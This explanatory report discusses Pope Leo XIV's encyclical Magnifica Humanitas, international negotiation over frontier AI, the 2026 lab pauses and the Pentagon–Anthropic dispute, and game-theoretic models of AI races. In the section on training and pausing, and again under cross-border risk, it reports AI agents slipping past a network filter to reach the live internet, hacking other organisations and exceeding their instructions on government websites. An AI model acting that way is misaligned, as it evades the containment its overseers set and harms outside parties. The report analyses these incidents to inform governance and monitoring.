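# Diplomacy and international negotiation over AI as an alternative to a culture of power

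## What do "culture of power" and "culture of negotiation" mean, and what is AI diplomacy?

AI diplomacy is the part of foreign policy in which governments negotiate over who may build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems and what armies and companies may do with them. Pope Leo XIV called for a shift from a "culture of power" to a "culture of negotiation" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) to deal extensively with AI. The letter is dated 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. Leo addressed it to everyone, not only the Catholic Church's 1.4 billion members, as Maryann Cusimano Love notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026).

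Both phrases appear in the fifth and last chapter of the 245-paragraph letter (paragraphs 182 to 228), which is mostly about war rather than AI policy.

### The two cultures

Leo frames the letter with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, a people with one language and one technology raise a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, gives each family a stretch of the ruined city wall to rebuild. In chapter five, Leo uses the two projects to represent two ways of running the world.

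In paragraph 188 Leo XIV describes the culture of power as one in which "the availability of resources and the ability to dominate" tend to set the agenda and the criteria for decisions. The common good then drops into the background, and the suffering of peoples at war counts for less than strategic interest. In paragraph 185 he writes, without naming any country, that some powers want to keep their supremacy, others want to seize it, and local conflicts are multiplying. He also complains there of a seemingly limitless race to develop ever more powerful technologies or to control them.

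Leo says four things feed the culture of power: the normalization of war, the pursuit of greater military power, the crisis of multilateralism, and a "false realism" that denies any alternative. The last two are the most directly relevant to diplomacy.

Multilateralism means cooperation among many states under common rules, as at the United Nations (UN), whereas bilateral dealings involve only two. Leo argues in paragraphs 201 to 203 that multilateral institutions have weakened, partly because of structural faults and partly because states lack the will to support or reform them. After the communist governments of Europe fell in 1989, economies globalized without a matching political framework, on an almost blind faith that markets would bring democracy and stability. A nationalist and fundamentalist reaction followed, along with a "disorderly and conflict-ridden multipolarism", meaning several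 centres of power with little trust between them. Governments now weaken or bypass the courts that settle disputes between states and deal with war crimes, and they neglect disarmament and conflict prevention.

Leo uses "false realism" to mean the belief that war is an inevitable part of human nature, which leaves only the question of how and when to fight. In paragraph 205, he calls Realpolitik, or policy based on power and advantage, irresponsible because it leads people to resignation. Realists often make the same charge against those who don't prepare for conflict. Leo's argument in paragraph 204 is more practical and doesn't depend on theology. Cold War deterrence involved two sides, but there are now many more armed actors and battlefields, and a balance among many is more fragile.

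The "healthy realism" of paragraph 218 also begins with interests, fears, constraints and power, but uses them to work out what is achievable. Its instruments are "credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiations", along with conflict prevention and the protection of civilians. By calling for guarantees that are "verifiable", Leo grants that promises alone are not enough.

Paragraph 221 describes a culture of negotiation, in which "dialogue and diplomacy become the standard means of resolving ...". Leo takes the idea from Giorgio La Pira, the mayor of Florence, who hoped in a speech in Rome on 4 September 1962 that "the method of negotiation, of encounter, of convergence" would replace the method of war. Leo wants this method to become a culture, a commitment that more and more people and governments share, and he expects it to work only gradually.

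In paragraphs 224 to 226, Leo says diplomats should talk with all parties, including those whom others find inconvenient or do not accept as negotiators. They should also negotiate shared rules on the use of digital technologies and work through international organizations, above all the UN. He calls the UN essential, though he says its present weaknesses show "the need for profound reforms". He does not specify the reforms or propose a new body for AI.

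### Where AI comes in

Paragraph 221 is about conflict in general and does not mention AI, so applying the phrase "culture of negotiation" to AI extends Leo's words.

The letter gives some support for this extension. The strongest is in paragraph 110, where Leo XIV describes "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. Paragraph 185 also describes a technology race, although Leo writes "technologies" there and not AI. Paragraphs 197 to 200, on weapons, call for an international framework to curb the technological arms race. Paragraph 225, on cyberspace, does name AI, which attackers use to help run cyberattacks, manipulate data and conduct influence campaigns. Leo wants shared rules because victims often cannot identify their attackers, so a government may strike back too hard or at the wrong party.

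Leo's remedy is to "disarm" AI. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he compared AI with nuclear energy and recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, in remarks that Love quotes for the Arms Control Association. In paragraph 110, disarming AI means taking it out of monopoly control, opening it to debate and "preventing it from dominating humanity". The nuclear comparison is loose, because inspectors could not count progress on these aims the way they count warheads. Leo comes closer to a policy in paragraph 107, where he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also observes in paragraph 5 that the main drivers of technology are now private companies, often with more resources than many governments. Diplomacy between states can influence these companies only through the governments that have authority over them.

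The Holy See, the Church's central government, can press its case in ways that few other religious bodies can. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states, signs treaties in its own name, and is a permanent observer at the UN, without a vote. In July 2026 it presented the encyclical at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, according to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano presenta la encíclica Magnifica Humanitas en la cumbre* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, organizes the summit. Leo told participants in a message that the Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reported that the Holy See stressed international cooperation.

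The pope's ambassador to the United States, the nuncio, spoke on the same theme at an event at Georgetown University. Speakers there said that the encyclical offers moral guidance without policy steps, according to Spirit FM's *Apostolic nuncio calls for 'moral voice' in AI development*. That description seems fair, and it also shows the limits of the Holy See's position. The Holy See can urge rivals to talk and offer them a vocabulary, but it has no AI industry of its own that it could agree to restrain if others did the same.

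### Is Leo fair to realists?

Giovanni Orsina, a political historian at LUISS University in Rome, thinks Leo compares the two realisms unfairly. In Il Foglio's *Leo XIV’s morality without politics versus President Trump’s politics without morality* (2026), Orsina objects that Leo treats taking force and the tragic side of life into account almost as a moral failing, then praises a healthy realism that starts from power but always stops "one step short of coercion". In Leo's section on building peace, Orsina finds attitudes, words and spiritual practices but "not a single lever capable of compulsion", and so nothing that would move an actor who refuses.

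Orsina supports this point with the example of Nehemiah, Leo's own hero. In the Bible, Nehemiah was a military governor for the Persian Empire. His builders worked with one hand and held weapons in the other, and he later beat offenders and tore out their hair. Leo mentions that Nehemiah faced opposition but leaves out the weapons. Orsina also criticizes the alternative, calling Donald Trump's approach "politics without morality".

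Flavio Felice, who teaches the history of political doctrines at the Pontifical Lateran University, replied five days later. Sandro Magister summarizes the reply in Diakonos' *Pope Leo's "Disarmed" Peace, Under the Critical Lens of a Political Historian*. Felice holds that Leo's ideal is Augustine's *tranquillitas ordinis* (the tranquillity of order), a fragile balance that is always mixed with conflict and complete only in heaven. Felice cites paragraph 218 as evidence, but Magister is unpersuaded because that paragraph doesn't mention force either.

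Felice seems to answer the charge of utopianism, but the charge about compulsion still stands. It is the more serious one for AI, because the parties to any agreement would have to decide what to do about a state that stays out, or that joins and cheats. Leo offers little on this beyond "verifiable guarantees", which would help to expose cheating, and regret at the weakening of international courts. Those courts can at least rule against an unwilling government, though they depend on other governments to enforce the ruling.

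Sympathetic readers disagree about how much strength healthy realism allows. Federico Ottavio Reho works at the Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party, Europe's main centre-right party. In *Between Babel and Power Politics*, Reho (2026) draws on the Congress of Vienna and the rebuilding of Europe after 1945 to argue that international order rests on power, legitimacy and ethics together. On this view, a balance of power obliges states to recognize one another's existence and rights, and Christians should not demonize it. Reho concludes that Europe needs a common defence, with Catholics as its conscience. This fits well with paragraph 218 but less well with paragraph 204, where Leo treats the return of "armed equilibrium" as part of the problem.

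Responsible Statecraft's *In an age of 'false realism,' Pope Leo presses for strategic restraint* gives the same passages nearly the opposite reading, as a case for institutions that slow escalation. According to the article, these institutions are needed more because AI shortens the time leaders have to decide, and officials may know that an intrusion has happened well before they know who was behind it.

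### The quarrel over just war

Just war theory, which Augustine and Thomas Aquinas did most to shape, sets the conditions under which a state may rightly fight, including a just cause, the exhaustion of peaceful means, proportionate harm and the sparing of civilians. In a sentence in paragraph 192 that has drawn much of the public argument, Leo XIV wrote that the theory is "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He made this judgment "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

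The dispute began before the encyclical appeared. In April, US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, invoked just war theory to defend the war with Iran and told the pope to "be careful" with theology. According to OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026), Leo answered in June, on a flight to Spain, that "there is no just war there." He added that the theory came from centuries when people could not imagine today's weapons.

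Providence's *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026) makes the fullest case against Leo. It argues that force used in a just cause and with right intention is more than permissible, and that Augustine considered it an act of charity toward the victims and even the wrongdoers. It concludes that the moral criteria apply in any age, whatever the technology. The writer George Weigel made a similar argument against Pope Francis in 2022. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he argued that just war reasoning rests on natural law, whose truths do not change with new circumstances. Providence also reports a complaint from Father Gerald Murray, a canon lawyer, that paragraph 226 encourages global governance and excessive regulation. This seems overstated, since Leo asks there for a reformed UN but assigns it no new powers over AI.

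Leo's defenders mostly reply that he rejected less than the word "outdated" suggests. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, Tobias Winright points out that Leo applies last resort, proportionality and the immunity of noncombatants a few paragraphs later, when he discusses AI weapons. Winright quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who takes "outdated" to refer to any use of those principles to permit war for purposes beyond strict defence. The theologian Anna Rowlands, in Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026), describes Leo's aim as something like "just war theory plus". Winright, despite defending Leo, would have preferred "updated" to "outdated", as would the critic in Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’*.

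They differ on where Catholic teaching is heading. In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington (2026) welcomes a larger change, in which he sees peace-building, multilateralism and nonviolence moving toward the centre of Catholic teaching. In November, Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?*, still treated the matter as an open question.

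In a footnote to paragraph 192, Leo quotes Francis's warning against stretching self-defence to cover "preventive" attacks. On that view, a state could hardly justify bombing a rival's data centre merely because it feared what the rival might build there. An AI agreement consistent with Leo's view would need some other means of enforcement.

### The vocabulary of agreements and of frontier AI

Negotiations can produce documents with very different legal force. A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, member states may not make, hold or use nuclear weapons.

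For most treaties, signing is only the first step. A state must then ratify the treaty, which means formally accepting its obligations, often after a vote in parliament. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and the country has never ratified it. A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, usually once a set number have done so. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications and entered into force in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth. A treaty in force still does not bind the states that stay out. Leo XIV praises the nuclear ban in paragraph 194 but fears that it may remain "largely symbolic" because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same problem.

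A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for instance, 28 countries and the European Union recognized that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Governments can agree on such a text quickly and abandon it without breaking any law. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals, usually without limiting their arsenals. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Verification is how parties check that everyone is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections.

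An AI agreement might cover frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse instead of doing a single job. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. The six arises because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

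Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that create "systemic risk", so the model in the example would fall just below the threshold. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It leaves out the computing used later to run the model, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models over time.

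## Who decides about advanced AI now, and why move decisions to international bodies?

The companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether to train, pause or release them. Armed forces decide how to use the models in war, though a supplier may try to write limits into its contract. Both arrangements came under strain in 2026.

### Training, pausing and release

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) to search the web. OpenAI had tried to confine it to a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended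 on 1 October.

OpenAI imposed this pause on itself and chose the conditions for lifting it. The company said publicly that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first, in July, came after a rogue OpenAI system hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI then adopted new monitoring rules (Fortune, 2026). Automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

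Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, took a different view that August. It pointed to its 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

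In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces some hard commitments with public goals and adds risk reports every three to six months. By the end of May the company had revised the policy three more times.

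AI laboratories' safety pledges seem to have some value, although thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics concluded they are worth nothing. Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

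Public law affects these decisions, but mostly indirectly. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. OpenAI itself is asking the US Congress for national safety requirements.

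### Use in war

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that US forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic could not see how its models were used, so, according to the same reports, it asked the Pentagon afterwards.

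By then the two sides were already in dispute. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

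In January, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new scaling policy, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from defence contracts, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth later designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

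The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin found that the Department was free to choose another supplier but had no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that officials had threatened to treat the same company as essential to national security. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

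On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A related case in another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, was open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

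The government has a serious argument. An army needs to know that the tools it relies on will work, and a private company has no mandate to decide how a country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's critics and defenders can agree that a contract is a poor place to settle the question. Soon after the break, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with its own red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes with some disbelief that when OpenAI was asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, it replied that it could terminate the contract.

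### The argument for transferring authority

Leo XIV argues that societies should not leave pivotal decisions to technology elites alone, in the summary that Love gives for the Arms Control Association. That is an argument for wider participation, and a national parliament could satisfy much of it. The case for moving decisions above the national level needs more, and rests on four premises:

1. The risks of advanced AI cross borders.
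2. Most people exposed to those risks have no say in the decisions that create them.
3. Developers and militaries judge their own case.
4. Competition punishes any company or country that stops alone.

If all four hold, companies and governments acting separately will take more risk than the people exposed to it would accept, and no company or government can fix this alone.

**Do the risks cross borders?** The incidents of 2026 show that the risks extend beyond the laboratory. Besides the Hugging Face attack, a Meta model under development hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Condon reports that OpenAI agents also went beyond their instructions on US government websites, though the agencies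 involved found no disclosure of nonpublic information. The government victims were American, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so these cases are better evidence of harm outside the company than of harm outside the country. But an agent that can reach one server on the internet can usually reach a server abroad just as easily, and an engineered disease would also spread across borders.

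Other risks are mainly domestic. If the Pentagon used AI to watch Americans, most of the victims would be Americans, whose own legislature could forbid it. In February, several advocacy groups wrote to Congress that citizens should not have to rely on a company to protect their constitutional rights, because "That is Congress's job" (quoted in Axios, *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 2026). The case for an international body is much weaker on this issue because the people most affected can already act through their own government.

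**Do the people exposed have no say?** "No say" is an exaggeration. Europeans have some influence through the AI Act, and Americans can vote for a Congress that regulates. A Kenyan or an Indonesian has almost none over a training run in California, and Venezuelans had none over the software that US forces reportedly used in Caracas. (How poorer states might gain a real voice is a problem for any negotiation.)

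Still, people often accept the effects of decisions made abroad. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in other countries suffer, yet few conclude that the world needs a single central bank. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect deserved a vote on it, nearly everyone would have to vote on nearly everything. The premise therefore needs a threshold for how serious the effects must be. It is most persuasive for harms that are grave and hard to reverse, such as a pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems, and much less persuasive for ordinary commercial effects.

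There is strong evidence that developers and militaries judge their own conduct. OpenAI based its safety case, the formal argument that a system is safe enough, on the wrong assumption that its model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI then decided for itself when its fix was good enough. Anthropic used its own report to decide that it did not need to pause, at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if the companies acted in good faith, they would still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic appoints them, and in February it said that its current models did not yet require the review.

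OpenAI did stop, so a company judging its own case does not always decide in its own favour. In the military dispute, judges did review the government's punishment of a supplier, but they did not rule on whether Claude was fit to select human targets, and the appeals court largely deferred to Hegseth on military risk. Under "all lawful uses", the Department is the first to interpret the law that applies to the military's own choices. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), a former Pentagon official said the Department already has sufficient policies on AI and autonomous weapons. It may, but a department's own policies are not an independent check.

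This premise establishes a need for outsiders, but they don't have to be foreign. A national inspectorate with access to the laboratories would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, though less independent of its own government's army.

Anthropic gave the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone as a main reason for dropping its safety pledge. It wrote in February that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

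Companies have an obvious motive to say this, and OpenAI did pause twice in one summer and remain at the frontier. But the pauses lasted two weeks or less, and a company that can absorb a delay that short could not absorb a year's delay. OpenAI's new monitoring also has a 20% compute overhead, and a less careful rival could put that computing power into better models.

The Pentagon dispute is better evidence, because Anthropic did hold out. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and a competitor signed its own deal almost at once. Hegseth had told Anthropic in their meeting that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The largest customer added to ordinary market pressure by trying to make an example of the company that refused.

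The same logic applies between countries. Condon reports that in September Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was "leading China by a lot". One could draw the opposite conclusion, since a country with a large lead can slow down with the least risk of falling behind. Trump evidently wants to protect the lead rather than use it to slow down. A national law could stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it could not bind Chinese ones. Whether this contest is really a race that nobody can leave is a separate question, which depends on what each side expects to gain by winning.

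The argument holds up under these tests, but in a narrower form than its supporters sometimes give it. It applies to severe cross-border risks that rival states would both have to restrain. Even for those risks, it supports common rules more directly than a new institution, because two governments could in principle adopt the same limits in a bilateral deal without giving a third party authority over either.

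### Setting limits, inspecting and running projects

People who want "international control" of AI may have different powers in mind. An international body could set limits, such as a cap on training compute or a ban on a certain use. It could inspect what laboratories and governments are doing and report the results. Or it could train frontier models itself, in place of national companies.

Existing institutions already separate the powers to set limits, inspect facilities and run research. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but relies mainly on governments to report their own figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites but doesn't own the reactors. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs large experiments but has no authority over other laboratories' experiments.

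Cross-border risk and competitive pressure are reasons for common limits. If every developer must stop at the same point, none falls behind by stopping. The conflict of interest is a fairly strong reason for inspection, since a government is unlikely to accept a rival's report on itself. Inspection could also be useful before any limits exist. Anthropic admits that it often cannot tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that this uncertainty weakens its case to others for joint action. Independent inspectors would face the same scientific problem, but other governments would have more reason to believe them.

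A person can accept all four premises and still deny that an international body should build frontier AI. That conclusion requires a further argument, either that national projects would remain too dangerous even under limits and inspection, or that the benefits would otherwise go to too few people. Supporters of a joint project do make such arguments, but they have much more to justify, because the project would need a site, a budget, a chain of command and rules on who may use the result.

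### Objections and replies

International bodies act more slowly than AI develops. Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026, while the nuclear test ban treaty that governments signed in 1996 has still not entered into force. A limit that diplomats agree on this year may be obsolete before the last parliament ratifies it. Governments can reduce the problem by putting the principle in a treaty and letting a technical committee update the specific limits. The Montreal Protocol works roughly this way, since members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. This would help keep limits up to date but would not help in emergencies, because no assembly of states could meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to investigate an alarm.

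A related complaint is that such bodies lack expertise. Most of the people who understand frontier models now work for the companies, which pay far more than an international civil service. A body could hire experts, as the IAEA hires nuclear inspectors, but this only partly answers the complaint because nuclear physics changes much more slowly than AI. Still, OpenAI misjudged its own network despite its expertise, and an inspector who couldn't build a model could still ask what happens if the filter fails.

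Others object to giving authoritarian governments a vote. In a body where each state has one vote, governments that censor and spy on their own citizens could help write the rules for everyone else. They might protect their own surveillance while restricting the companies of freer countries, or send inspectors to steal designs. This is a good reason to be careful about the voting rules, but a weaker reason to refuse any agreement, because no majority could impose a treaty on the United States without its consent. Members can also weight the votes, as the International Monetary Fund does, or give some states a veto, as in the UN Security Council. Each safeguard has drawbacks. For example, a state with a veto can block action against its own cheating.

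Countries with different political values can still share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Any agreement on frontier AI has to include China because China can build frontier AI. An agreement among democracies alone would be more comfortable to negotiate, but it would not bind the main competitor.

The Pentagon dispute shows that elections don't guarantee restraint, since a democratic government punished a company partly for refusing to allow mass surveillance of that government's own citizens. But the company could sue the government, and won in one court. Few companies in authoritarian states could hope to do the same. An international body with real powers over companies would need its own courts, or would have to leave enforcement to countries whose courts work.

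The loss of accountability is a harder objection to answer. Trump wrote in February that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and voters can remove a president but not an international official. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organizations are unlikely ever to be democratic, because citizens are too far from the decisions to understand or control them. Supporters can reply that voters don't choose the head of OpenAI either, and that a treaty needs national approval, which in the United States usually means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That reply works for a treaty with specific limits, which legislators can read before they vote, but it works badly for a body that can later give itself new tasks.

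The most serious objection is that a world authority over AI might itself become a danger. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past tyrannies, because it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its subjects a better life. An authority that alone controlled the most capable AI would be even harder to resist. Leo's own demand that AI be free from monopoly control would apply to such an authority as much as to a company.

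The strength of this objection depends on what powers the body would have. A body that publishes inspection reports could abuse little beyond the secrets it learns. A body that sets limits could favour some members unfairly, but it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. A single world project would concentrate the technology itself, and it is hard to think of a voting rule that would reliably restrain whoever controlled the machines. Supporters of a single project say that several competing projects are dangerous too. They may be right, but the choice is at best between two serious risks.

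### Subsidiarity

Catholic social teaching divides authority in cases like this by the principle of subsidiarity, which assigns each decision to the lowest level able to make it well and obliges higher levels to help lower ones without absorbing them. Pius XI gave the principle its classic statement in 1931. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach and said that it too should follow subsidiarity, dealing with problems too large for individual states and leaving the rest to them. The European Union's founding treaty includes a version of the principle. In areas where the Union shares authority with its member states, it acts only when they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

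Subsidiarity can favour international bodies, though people often invoke it against them, since a level that cannot do a job has no claim to keep it. Nehemiah's wall, where each family built its own stretch, fits the principle well. But the stretches also had to join up, because a family that built its section perfectly would still be exposed if its neighbour left a gap.

The principle would divide the decisions raised by the events of 2026 among several levels. An emergency stop belongs in the laboratory, where staff can act within minutes, although a law should probably require it and protect the employee who orders it. Rules on surveillance of Americans belong to Congress. Routine inspection of companies could remain national, as long as other states had some way to check the inspectors. International bodies are best suited to deciding limits that a country would keep only if its rivals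 did too, such as a cap on the most dangerous training runs. States would also need a shared way to check compliance.

Opponents can accept all of this and still refuse to move decisions to an international body, arguing that no such body can make them well. Subsidiarity does not settle that dispute, because the answer depends on how competent the body is and whether rivals would keep their word. A government that expects the others to cheat will prefer to rely on its own strength.

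## Would superior strength be safer than negotiated limits?

Whether a government should expect its rivals to cheat depends partly on what they would gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out. Supporters and opponents of negotiated limits both appeal to the same simple game.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, which here means holding back their most dangerous AI projects. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and each state prefers outcomes where its own number is higher.

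| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise does not change the result, because a state that has signed still gains by breaking its word.

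But governments deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each state values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. A patient government that expects the relationship to last has a *d* close to 1. Suppose also that each state restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, then races permanently.

Restraint forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats and is caught after one round gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth at least as much when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Keeping its word can therefore be worth more to a state than cheating, even if it values the next round less than half as much as this one.

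Cooperation is harder to sustain if cheating stays hidden. A cheat who escapes notice for *k* rounds collects 4 each round before the payoff drops to 1, so cooperation holds only if *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3. Four hidden rounds require a *d* of about 0.76, and ten require about 0.90. Inspectors may be able to speed up detection, which would make cooperation much easier to sustain.

### If the racer fears its own machine

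In the table, each state's best outcome is to race while the other shows restraint. That may be wrong if the racer could lose control of what it builds. If the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4, and A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, then restraint earns A an average of 3*p* and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is then at least as good for A as racing when *p* is at least 1/2.

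This game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states show restraint and one where both race. A state that trusts its partner to show restraint has no reason to cheat, so the difficulty is mostly in assuring each state that the other will do so.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for how high the risk must be before a mutual pause is better than racing alone. In the rule, *W* is the value of winning with the AI under control, *D* is the harm from losing control, and *q* is the chance of losing control. If a mutual pause is worth 0, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be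 good should therefore prefer a mutual pause once the risk passes 10%. The post points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more.

The post also correctly argues that the fear of losing to a rival can never turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear does raise the amount of trust required. With a 20% risk and the same ninefold harm, a state needs to be about 44% confident of its rival's restraint if losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be about 62% confident.

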